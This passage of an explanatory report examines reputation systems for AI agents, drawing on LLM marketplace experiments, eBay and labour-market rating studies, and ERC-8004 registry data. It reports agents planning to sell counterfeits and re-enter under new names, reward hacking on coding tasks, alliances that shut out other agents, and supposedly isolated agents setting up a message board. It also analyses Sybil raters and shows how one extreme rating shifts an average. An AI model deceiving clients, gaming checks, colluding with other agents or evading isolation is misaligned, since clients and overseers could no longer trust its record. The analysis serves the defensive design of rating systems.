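When a deposit was added to ratings, the average number of counterfeit sales over five runs of each version fell from 45.8 to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. The counterfeit share of sales fell from about 13% to 3%. According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier experiment with human buyers and language-model sellers also found that warrants reduced deception. Neither result shows what ratings achieve, because ratings were present with and without the deposit.

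Counterfeit sales also depended heavily on the set-up. In a further test, sellers could talk to each other and received messages about financial trouble. Counterfeit sales in the ratings-only market averaged between 7 and 10 per run, far fewer than in the main experiment, where sellers couldn't talk. Warrants nearly eliminated counterfeits when sellers faced higher fees or debts, but made little difference in a price war, where counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 with ratings alone.

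### Dropped names and false reports

Before sellers acted, Lei and colleagues asked about their plans. In the ratings-only market, every seller showed an intention to cheat before leaving, 63% intended to return under a new identity, and 43% planned to cheat before the first ratings appeared. Some sellers later did re-enter strategically. The questions may have prompted these plans, but the answers show at least that GPT-4o could identify whitewashing as an option. The experiment didn't measure how much harm whitewashing caused, which would require comparison with a market where no seller could change identity.

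Zhu and colleagues tested false reports by adding two attackers that never gave anything, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still ended up better off than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less to agents that repeatedly refused to give. But there were only two attackers, and they kept the same names throughout. In Cairn's simulations, slander and collusion became serious problems when the attackers approached half the population.

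*Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which one party runs zero, three, six or nine false sellers, and buyers either can or can't see reputations. The sellers run on Gemini 3 Flash, and the false ones write in five different styles. Every seller starts with a reputation of 0.8, so the party running the false sellers can gain a lot by replacing an identity whose score has collapsed.

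In a training experiment in the same market, a buyer based on Qwen 3.5 9B detected more than 87% of false sellers, even as their number grew from three to six or seven. The buyer may have recognised them from their listings, so the figure doesn't show how much the reputation scores helped.

### Reputation that nobody designed

Agents sometimes start to take their reputations into account without any rating system. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026) reports on groups of five coding agents that had to share one computer. Each agent had 1,000 credits and its own programming tasks, with a 25-minute deadline for each task. To get time on the computer, the agents bid credits, exchanged private messages and voted on the order. They did up to four tasks in a row and could keep notes from one task to the next.

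Although the agents had instructions to decide mainly by price, some remembered deals they had made and gave up a better place to keep them. One agent explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify the negotiations, and found concern for reputation in 30% of rounds with Claude Opus 5, 10% with Kimi K3 and 6% with GLM-5.3. They found none with four of the eight models, and most of those four were small or cheap.

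This behaviour depended on memory. When GLM-5.3 agents couldn't remember earlier rounds, concern for reputation fell from 6% to zero and alliance formation from 27% to zero. This suggests the agents weren't just repeating polite phrases, because they talked about reputation only when it could affect later rounds.

But an informal reputation can serve the agents at other people's expense. Some alliances shut out agents with equally good claims to the computer, and many deals later collapsed into bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether these arrangements helped the agents finish more work. They also cite an incident at OpenAI, described by the evaluation organisation METR, in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents set up a message board and pressed each other to keep commitments. An agent known for keeping its word to other agents may not be reliable for its client.

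### Passing a check by cheating

All these records are only as reliable as the checks behind them. METR reported in June 2026 that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. While developing their experiment, Kumar and colleagues also saw several cases of reward hacking on an earlier set of coding tasks. In reward hacking, an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended.

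Exploiting tests could greatly inflate an agent's reputation. Suppose an agent passes 90 of 100 checks, but 30 of those passes come from exploiting the test. The Beta rule gives it a score of 0.89 if every pass counts, and 0.60 if the validator notices the cheating and counts those 30 passes as failures. A client who sees only the higher score would overestimate both the agent's ability and its honesty.

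### What the games leave out

The table shows which experiments bear on each of the three questions.

| Experiment | Choice of partners | Own conduct | Dropped names or false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Agents cut off low-rated partners | Improved, but mixed with partner choice | Not tested |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Partners assigned at random | Longer record helped two models | Not tested |
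| Zhu and colleagues | Partners assigned, but cheats received less | Improved with gossip | Mostly withstood false reports |
| Yang and colleagues | Built into the simulation | Improved only with an added note | Names fixed |
| Lei and colleagues | No market without ratings | No market without ratings | Sellers planned to re-enter |
| *Agent Bazaar* | Reputation visible or hidden | Not the focus of the design | Number of false sellers varied |
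| Kumar and colleagues | Agents formed alliances | Some kept costly promises | Not tested |

None of these experiments compared a reputation that agents could sell with one that they couldn't, so they can't show what non-transferability adds. In most of them, a record stayed with the same agent because the game offered no way to move it.

Xia and Wang compared separate records for each capability with a single pooled record, using simulations and past results from language-model agents. But those agents never saw their records, so the comparison tests whether records help identify good agents (screening), not whether they deter bad behavior (discipline). RepuNet stored the situation and role with each reputation, but Ren and colleagues didn't test it without those labels.

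The small games also make honesty easier than it would be in a real market. Gatta and colleagues expect trouble where reputation brings in business, one act of cheating can earn a lot, and a new identity is easy to get. The donation games have something like the first condition but not the other two. A donor who refuses to give saves the same small amount however trusted it is, and it can't come back under another name. The recipient also knows at once what the donor did, whereas in the code-review example only 18% of skimmed reviews are discovered.

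These games also have no operators who could swap an agent's model, sell its key, or close it down and keep the money. To test non-transferability, researchers could run the same market twice, letting operators sell their agents' identities in only one version, and compare how well past records predict the quality of later work. They would also need to check whether operators about to leave did worse work when they couldn't sell the identities.

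## What human marketplaces show

Unlike the agents in most of these experiments, human sellers on eBay could take a buyer's money and leave, or return under a new name. Economists have spent more than twenty years studying how ratings affected these sellers.

### What a good name is worth

Sellers with better ratings often get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions or sell better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment that separated the effect of ratings from these differences by having one man sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author who dealt in vintage postcards, had an eBay identity with a net score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. He created seven new identities, sorted his postcards into matched pairs of lots, and chose at random which lot in each pair to sell under his established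 name.

Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. Under that name, 63% of lots sold, compared with 56% under the new names. The price difference was barely significant in a one-sided test, and Swanson's regular customers may account for some of it. When each bidder is counted once per lot, his past buyers made up 24% of bidders under the established name and 11% under the new ones.

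The same premium on a $40 code review would be about $3 a job. Under the honesty condition with the earlier assumptions, that would deter an agent from cheating once to gain about $21, but not from cheating on every job to save $14 each time. To deter repeated cheating, an established agent would have to get much more work than a new one, and Swanson's established name sold only 12% more lots than the new ones. The difference could be much larger for agents if client software always picks the agent with the highest score.

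In a smaller test, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. The identities with complaints then sold 14 of 35 lots and those without sold 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Buyers had good reason to care about complaints about a seller. In eBay data from 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier complaint. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the number beside the seller's name, which was positive ratings minus negative ones. To those buyers, a seller with thirteen positives and one negative looked the same as a seller with twelve positives and no negatives. Client software that reads only a single score like this from an agent's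 record would always miss the same difference.

### Trade between strangers

In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested feedback in a laboratory where every report was true and nobody could change names. They had 144 students trade for 30 rounds, half as buyers and half as sellers. A buyer could keep 35 cents or send it to the seller. If the seller shipped the item, both ended the round with 50 cents. If the seller shipped nothing, the seller ended with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

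Each student took part in one of three markets. In the first two, no buyer met the same seller twice.

| Market | What buyers knew | How often buyers ordered | Completed trades, relative to the first market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Nothing about the seller | 37% | 1 |
| Strangers with feedback | The seller's full shipping record | 56% | 2.8 |
| Fixed partners | The partner's full shipping record | 83% | About 5 |

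Feedback improved trade partly by letting buyers screen sellers. Buyers ordered 65% of the time from sellers who had shipped their last order and 33% of the time from those who hadn't. The end of the game is better evidence that feedback also disciplined sellers. Trade with feedback was fairly steady until the last two rounds and then collapsed, although the sellers were the same people with the same records. A few still shipped in the final round, when doing so could no longer win them future orders. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' donation games reacted to a known last round in much the same way.

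Feedback worked less well than a lasting partnership even though buyers had complete records in both markets. One reason is that buyers trusted every seller less after being cheated, so honest sellers lost some business because of dishonest ones.

Buyers also did badly with newcomers. A buyer who ordered from a seller with no record earned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents from not buying at all. Since a delivered item was worth 50 cents, these newcomers must have shipped about 62% of the time. The first buyer took the risk that the seller wouldn't ship, and every later buyer could see the result for free. A client that tries an unknown code-reviewing agent is in the same position, which is an argument for the market to subsidise an agent's first few jobs.

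### The first bad rating and the last sales

In a market where sellers can leave, a bad rating can have a larger effect than Swanson's test found. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week when it received its first negative rating. If each rate lasted ten weeks, a seller that started with 100 sales a week would end up with 43 a week instead of 163.

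Later negative ratings did much less damage, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. The 2004 version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* includes a model that predicts this. In the model, a seller whose reputation has fallen has less to protect and so makes less effort. But a seller whose service was already getting worse would show the same pattern, and buyers may complain more readily about a seller who already has a complaint. The negative ratings were not assigned at random, so the sales figures can't show which explanation is right.

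Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. The theory predicts this for an operator on its last jobs. The same pattern could also appear if a failing business ships late, collects complaints and then closes. Buyers are harmed in both cases, and the lower rating comes too late to affect a seller that has left.

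An eBay seller who closes an account may be giving up their business, while an operator with fifty agents can abandon one agent's key and keep using the other 49.

### Why ratings rise

Ratings help clients only if bad work gets bad ratings. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers found in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb* that nearly 95% of properties on the site had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. According to Boston University, an earlier analysis by the same researchers compared Airbnb with about half a million hotels on TripAdvisor, which averaged 3.8 stars. Hotels and private homes differ in many ways, but the rating systems differ too, because Airbnb's hosts and guests rate each other.

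When both sides rate each other, an unhappy buyer may keep quiet for fear of a bad rating in return. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010) combined data from eBay and other sources with laboratory experiments and found that this reciprocity distorts which ratings people leave and the content of those ratings. Changing how feedback passes between the two sides produced more accurate records, more trust and more efficient trade.

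One such change is to hide each rating until both sides have submitted theirs or a deadline has passed. A large online labour market did this with a 14-day deadline, but its ratings kept rising. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found rising ratings there and in four other marketplaces. Their 2020 working paper of the same title reports that the share of the labour market's contracts with a perfect rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years.

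To check whether workers had improved, the researchers compared the stars with employers' written reviews. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers also trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. By this measure, lower standards explained more than half of the increase in ratings.

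Fear of retaliation wasn't the main cause. For ten months, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers would see. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more. The platform then began publishing the private ratings in batch averages, so workers generally couldn't tell who had given which rating. These ratings immediately began to rise, although the tone of the written comments changed little.

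Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers didn't want to harm workers' prospects. As perfect ratings become normal, a four-star rating hurts a worker more, so employers become more reluctant to give one and the average rises further.

Reluctance to give bad ratings doesn't affect an automated test of an agent's code, but it might affect a person who knows the agent's operator. A language model acting as the rater could also be too generous, and operators whose agents regularly hire each other have a reason to exchange praise.

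Suppose a careful reviewing agent satisfies 95% of its clients and a careless one satisfies 70%. If four in five dissatisfied clients still report success, the records show 99% and 94%, and software that accepts any agent above 90% will hire either.

Inflated ratings can still be informative to someone who knows how inflated they are. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data and a survey, and calculated that a buyer could identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability after 25 transactions, despite the bias in the ratings. Judging an agent may take more transactions, because an eBay buyer soon knows whether the parcel arrived and what was in it, while an agent's work may go unchecked. If validators check one code review in five, an agent needs 125 jobs to get 25 checked results, and its operator may have changed the model by then.

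### Bought praise and pooled records

Because a high rating is valuable, people try to get one without earning it. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels report that eBay's rules prohibited members from praising themselves through second accounts, demanding favours under threat of a bad rating, and buying or selling feedback. The rules show which abuses worried eBay, but not how often they happened.

Sellers could also raise their scores without breaking those rules. eBay combined the ratings a member received as a buyer and as a seller, so a seller could build a score by buying cheap goods and paying promptly. In the model in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, better sellers gain more from doing this, so a seller who does it is not necessarily dishonest. But paying on time is poor evidence that someone describes goods honestly. For the same reason, an agent's record as a client should be separate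 from its record as a worker.

The postcard experiment gives a rough idea of what an established account could be worth to someone who bought it. Someone selling 200 typical lots would earn about $246 more under Swanson's name than under a new one, before counting the extra sales. The advantage would not disappear quickly, because the new identities collected up to 17 positive ratings each during the experiment with no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The experiment also shows how hard it can be to tell who is behind an account, since the researchers received no sign that any bidder had noticed one man running all seven new identities.

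The labour market studied by Filippas and colleagues combined ratings for different kinds of work, including programming, graphic design and data entry, into one overall score. This score was the average across all of a worker's completed projects, weighted by their dollar value. A worker with five stars for a $10,000 programming project and one star for a $100 design job would have a score of 4.96. An employer would have to read the worker's history to find the bad design job.

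Skill and quality of work made up only 40% of each rating, and the other 60% covered availability, keeping to the schedule, communication and cooperation. Meeting deadlines probably carries over from programming to design better than technical skill does. If the same is true of agents, a market could keep separate skill ratings for each kind of work but pool the conduct ratings, which would give clients more evidence about agents new to a field.

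### Speed, new identities and the platform

Software agents work much faster than people, which makes their records easier to build and to exploit. Swanson's new identities needed weeks to collect a dozen or so ratings, while a reviewing agent could complete as many jobs in an afternoon. But if its clients' ratings stayed hidden for 14 days, as they could on the labour market, an agent doing 100 reviews a day could skim 1,400 before the first complaint appeared. If skimming saved $14 a review, its operator would save $19,600. A market for agents that hid ratings to prevent retaliation would therefore need to reveal them much sooner.

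The labour market also displayed a worker's score for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime score, presumably so that workers couldn't rely on old successes. Six months is a reasonable period for a freelancer, but an agent could run on several different models in that time.

An eBay member could easily register again and start from zero, with a sunglasses icon beside the new name for the first 30 days. The 8.1% premium for Swanson's established name is therefore a rough measure of the discount that newcomers had to accept, and it is small compared with what a seller could gain by keeping a buyer's money. Resnick and colleagues suggest that eBay's system may have worked because becoming a seller took enough time and skill to discourage dishonest people. This protection may largely disappear for AI agents, because an operator can write one script that registers a thousand of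 them.

Human marketplaces also had a company in charge. eBay pursued fraud, and the company running the labour market arbitrated disputes, certified skills and urged employers to leave ratings, which 81.8% of them did. The field evidence therefore comes from ratings backed by a platform, and the laboratory evidence from a market with fixed names and automatic, truthful reports. An open registry of agents can publish records without this support, but it can't keep out a banned operator that returns with a new key unless somebody knows who the operator is.

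## What the first public agent registries show

ERC-8004 has run as an open registry for AI agents since January 2026. Anyone can register an agent or rate one, and no company verifies who they are. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, covers every registration and rating on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from launch to 13 May 2026. The data show what happens to agent reputation when there is almost no control over who can submit ratings, but they don't test non-transferable reputation, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell.

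### What the registries record

ERC-8004 defines three registries, which are programs on a blockchain. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token of the type people trade as digital art. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The owner can replace this file at any time, though the old links stay on the blockchain. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) explains that the owner can also give the agent a separate wallet for its daily work, so the running agent doesn't need the key that controls the token.

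The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains the agent's number, the rater's address, a rating, and up to two tags for what the rating measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with details of the job and proof of payment. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. A rater can withdraw a rating, but the record stays visible.

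In a June 2026 record displayed by Quicknode, a rater gave a score of 82 for "accuracy" to an agent that turns compiled blockchain programs back into readable code. The rater described reading the agent's registration and files and confirming that it responded, but didn't mention giving it a program to work on. A client looking for accurate agents would find this score, although it may have nothing to do with accuracy.

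The first draft of Ethereum's standard, from August 2025, required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. The deployed version has no such requirement, so an agent can no longer stop an unhappy client from rating it, but strangers can now rate agents they have never used.

The validation registry would supply validation points. An agent names a validator and links to a piece of work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), the developers withdrew this registry for rework, and it was still missing from the official deployment on 9 September 2026. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the other two registries. Some teams use outside services to check work, but the official registries hold ratings from clients (or people who claim to be clients) and no results from validators.

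### The reader chooses the raters

The reputation registry has no overall score for an agent. Client software supplies a list of raters, and the contract returns the average of their ratings, across all tags or for a single tag. Suppose the code-reviewing agent has three ratings of 60 from companies the client knows and twenty ratings of 100 from unknown addresses. The client gets an average of 60 if it lists only the companies and 95 if it lists everyone.

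This was deliberate. Singh reports that people discussing the proposal argued early on that a single official number would invite gaming and monopoly. The choice also fits Cheng and Friedman's remedy for false identities, which is to start from participants the client already trusts. But a company hiring its first code reviewer may not know any of the raters, and then it can't use the registry to tell the three companies from the twenty strangers.

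### What a buyer gets

If the owner sells the token, the agent's feedback goes with it, because the reputation registry records every rating under the agent's number. The identity registry clears the agent's wallet at the same time, and the buyer has to authorise a new one before the agent can sign anything. This stops the seller's wallet from acting in the agent's name, but the average rating stays the same.

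According to Quicknode, the designers ruled out soulbound tokens because teams sometimes transfer agents and companies sometimes acquire them. Even the first draft, which had no tokens, let an agent's identity move to a new address. The company RNWY offers ERC-8004 agents an additional, non-transferable identity that stays with the owner's wallet.

The blockchain records every transfer of the token, so clients can detect a sale more easily than in Tadelis's models, where sales are hidden. Singh advises clients to check for changes of ownership before trusting an agent's history. However, an owner can sell the token without a recorded transfer by giving the buyer the key to the account that holds it.

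Researchers have found thousands of identity transfers, but the ones they can explain look like platforms delivering new identities to their first users, before those identities have any reputation to sell. Xiong and colleagues traced an account associated with Nookplot, a platform that registers agents and distributes their identities. The account received 6,975 identities at registration and passed on 6,909 of them, each to a different address. Another platform, Execution Market, passed on 125 of its 194 identities to 40 addresses.

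*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records 1,961 transfers among the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, over roughly two weeks. About 83% happened within 33 hours of the first registration, too soon for most agents to have earned a record worth buying. The dataset gives the sender, recipient and time of each transfer but no price, so some of the remaining 340 or so could have been sales.

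Xiong and colleagues report no sales of established identities either. However, the transfers they describe come from a sample of the largest recipients, and a sale made by handing over a key would not appear in either dataset. It is therefore unclear whether operators already trade in agents' reputations.

### Many registrations, few agents

The three blockchains had 173,473 registrations by 13 May. About 12,000 of these (7%) had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. The table shows the main results from Xiong and colleagues. BSC is BNB Smart Chain.

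| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
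| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file, and people had created almost half of the agents in batches of up to 182. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but it was usually copied from a template. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC.

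The 7% is only a rough guide to how many agents work. A service listed in a registration file is the owner's claim, and the agent behind it may be useless. But Xiong and colleagues counted a file as valid only if it contained the standard's exact identifier. On Base, another 25% of agents had a readable file without it, and some of those agents may work.

Many of the empty registrations had ratings, which is harder to explain. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file, so a client could not have learned from the registry what these agents did or how to contact them.

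### Ratings on different scales

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on an average rating. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few hostile raters must not be able to move the average at will, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulating the average must cost more than it can earn. They conclude that the registry meets none of these conditions.

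The ratings fail the first condition because raters choose their own tags and scales. On Base, 730 records with values above 100 gave an agent's revenue, in some cases thousands of dollars. On Ethereum, some raters using the tag "review" scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100. A 4 out of 5 and an 86 out of 100 are both good ratings, but the contract would average them to 45.

Filtering by tag keeps revenue figures out of an accuracy score, but it doesn't help when people use the same tag to mean two different things. It also makes a separate reputation for each capability possible, but doesn't guarantee it. Raters could tag a security audit as "security", "audit" or "quality", and a client that searched for only one of these tags would miss ratings filed under the others.

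Comparing ratings across blockchains gives another reason to doubt them. Some agents declare that they are registered on more than one chain, and if ratings reflect how good an agent is, its ratings on different chains should at least roughly agree. The correlation was only 0.05 among 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, and 0.14 among 28 rated on both Ethereum and Base. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The BSC result is the weaker evidence because nearly all of those agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare.

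### How one rating can set the average

The second condition fails because the contract takes a plain average and accepts almost any number as a rating. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, so they add up to *nm*. One more rating, *x*, changes the mean to (*nm* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + 1). An attacker who wants the mean to be τ can solve for *x*:

*x* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

If the code-reviewing agent has 99 ratings averaging 90, a rival can lower its average to 50 with a single rating of −3,910 (100 × 50 − 99 × 90). The contract would accept this rating because it allows values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. A longer record gives no real protection, since the attacker can submit a more negative rating.

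Restricting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this, but an attacker could still submit many ratings. Raising the average to τ would then take

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) ÷ (100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 70 would need 40 of them to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer ratings than that. Xiong and colleagues looked at tags that people seemed to use on a 100-point scale, and found that the median agent could reach an average of 90 with one additional rating. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

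On a scale of 0 to 100, a high average is easier to lower than to raise. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 needs fifty perfect ratings to reach 90, but six zeros are enough to pull a rival with 100 ratings averaging 95 below 90.

A median is much harder to move than a mean, because an attacker needs about half of all the ratings to control it. Using a median would protect an agent with many honest clients, but it would help less on BSC and Base, where flagged raters wrote more than 90% of the ratings.

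### Ratings without a job

The contract doesn't require raters to show that they used the agent. They can add evidence in the linked file, but at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

Some raters might have been real clients who didn't add a receipt. To check this, Xiong and colleagues looked for payments from raters on Base through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically. They counted any transfer of the type that x402 uses, to any recipient. Only 6.2% of raters had ever made one, and those raters had written 5.1% of the ratings. The rest could still have dealt with the agents they rated, by paying in some other way or using a free service. But x402 payments could support the ratings of at most about 190 raters on Base.

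Even a genuine proof of payment can be misleading. On Base, 770 ratings came with a declared proof of payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. For 669 of the 770, the proof contained a code that could be traced to an actual payment. All but one of those payments went into the shared escrow account of a single marketplace protocol, where the public data don't show which agent a payment was for. An operator could also create a genuine proof of payment by paying its own agent.

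A registry can get better evidence by limiting who writes the ratings. On Ethereum's discussion forum, the developers of Assay Protocol describe an escrow contract on Base that posts feedback automatically after every successful settlement. A client could choose to count only ratings from that contract, much like relying on a private marketplace's records. This would exclude ratings from strangers who never hired the agent. But as the developers describe it, only successful jobs produce a rating, so a failed security review might not be recorded.

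### The price of a good record

The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74, so the median agent had earned 259 times the cost of a rating.

An attacker would not gain all of an agent's income by changing its score, but even 1% of $0.70 would pay for two ratings. The fourth condition therefore fails easily. Most of these agents had little business, so the registries don't yet show how hard people would try to manipulate ratings when a good score could win them thousands of dollars of work.

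These prices are far below the $20 assumed earlier for a manufactured record. On Base, eighteen perfect ratings would cost about 5 cents, plus the fee for registering the agent. If clients accepted such a record, an operator caught cheating could replace its old record for almost nothing. Under the honesty condition, the code reviewer's record would then deter cheating only when the gain was less than one cent.

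### Who wrote the ratings

The rule against rating one's own agent applies only to particular addresses, so an operator can send a little money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there. Xiong and colleagues used these transfers to look for Sybil attacks. For each rater, they found the account that first sent it money for transaction fees, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged raters whose funding led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

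Shared funding suggests that one person controls the wallets but doesn't prove it. If two strangers withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange into new wallets, the exchange may be the first funder of both. Xiong and colleagues left out funding by smart contracts, but they describe no similar step for exchanges and no test of the method on wallets whose owners they knew. The method can also miss attackers who fund each wallet from a different source. The shares of flagged raters could therefore be too high or too low, and 90.6% is not the proportion of raters on Base known to be fake.

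The behavior of some groups is more convincing evidence of coordination. On BSC, one account had funded 20 raters that wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on BSC. 73% of the group's ratings were exactly 70. Even if most of the other flags on BSC were mistakes, a client reading ratings there would still mainly see the output of one coordinated group.

On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. It is hard to think of an honest reason for this. On Ethereum, a group of nine raters gave three agents 90 ratings, 89% of which were perfect scores.

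Large numbers of similar ratings can be innocent, though, since a monitoring service that tests whether thousands of agents are online would also write many nearly identical records. Liu found that a single address had written 645 of the 980 ratings of Ethereum's first 10,000 agents, but treats such concentration as a warning sign, not proof of misconduct. But a monitoring service would have little reason to spread its ratings over 80 wallets and abandon nearly all of them.

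When Xiong and colleagues removed every rating from flagged raters, most rated agents on BSC and Base had no ratings left. Across BSC, Base and Ethereum, about 6,000 of 34,461 rated agents kept at least one. The share was higher on Ethereum, partly because flagged raters had written less than half of the ratings there.

The effect on agents that kept some ratings differed between blockchains. On Ethereum, the median score among affected agents fell by 11 points, which suggests that flagged raters had been inflating scores. It fell by 15.9 points among those with a valid file and a declared service, which clients would be most likely to hire. On BSC, scores rose by a median of 9.1 points because flagged raters had given lower ratings than other raters. On Base, scores hardly changed. These differences make it unlikely that all flagged raters were trying to promote particular agents. The data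 don't show what motivated the rest, or whether any client lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

### The designers' answer

The designers aimed to make feedback public in a common format, and expected other people to build reputation systems for raters. They never meant the raw average to be a trust score. Ethereum's specification warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, and the deployed contract calculates an average only if the client supplies a list of raters.

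A client that lists only raters it trusts is unaffected if a stranger rates an agent at −155,000. This approach is less effective against the other problems. Xiong and colleagues argue that the expected reputation systems for raters don't yet exist, that tags still have no standard meaning, and that any outside service has to work with the same unreliable feedback. Some services, such as Helixa for agents on Base, calculate their own scores, but these help only the clients that use them.

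Leaving the scoring to others might work once the registry contains enough feedback from known clients. At present, a careful client that required each rating to come with evidence of a payment or a task would discard nearly all the feedback. It would then have to treat most agents as newcomers and rely on deposits or close checks.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations. The simplest is a standard test for whether a registration belongs to a live agent, so search tools can hide placeholders. Another is a public list of tags, each with a unit and an allowed range that the contract enforces. Both would make the registry easier to use, but a dishonest rater could still enter a false number within the allowed range.

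They recommend using a median or a trimmed mean (which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings) as the average, and limiting how much any one rater can contribute. The limit seems necessary, since one wallet on Base had submitted 1,181 ratings of a single agent. They would also require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task. If that is too demanding at first, the contract could report how many of an agent's ratings have such evidence.

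The fifth recommendation is to make influence expensive, either by requiring a deposit that a rater forfeits after a successful dispute or by giving more weight to raters who have paid more. An operator could still gain influence under payment weighting by paying its own agent. A deposit is harder to avoid, but it might discourage honest clients, who gain little from leaving a rating.

Finally, they suggest grouping raters by source of funds or verified identity and limiting each group's influence. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to any wallet that shares the owner's source of funds. This would have stopped the 20 raters on BSC from dominating the ratings there. But a filter based on funding alone could treat thousands of customers of one exchange as a single rater, and a patient attacker could evade it by funding each wallet separately. Verified identities would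 avoid both problems but would sacrifice the open access that ERC-8004 was designed to provide.

None of the six recommendations deals with the sale of an agent. Client software could itself look up an agent's last transfer and give less weight to ratings from before it, as suggested earlier for disclosed sales. This would not affect new identities that a platform transfers to their first users, because they have no earlier ratings.
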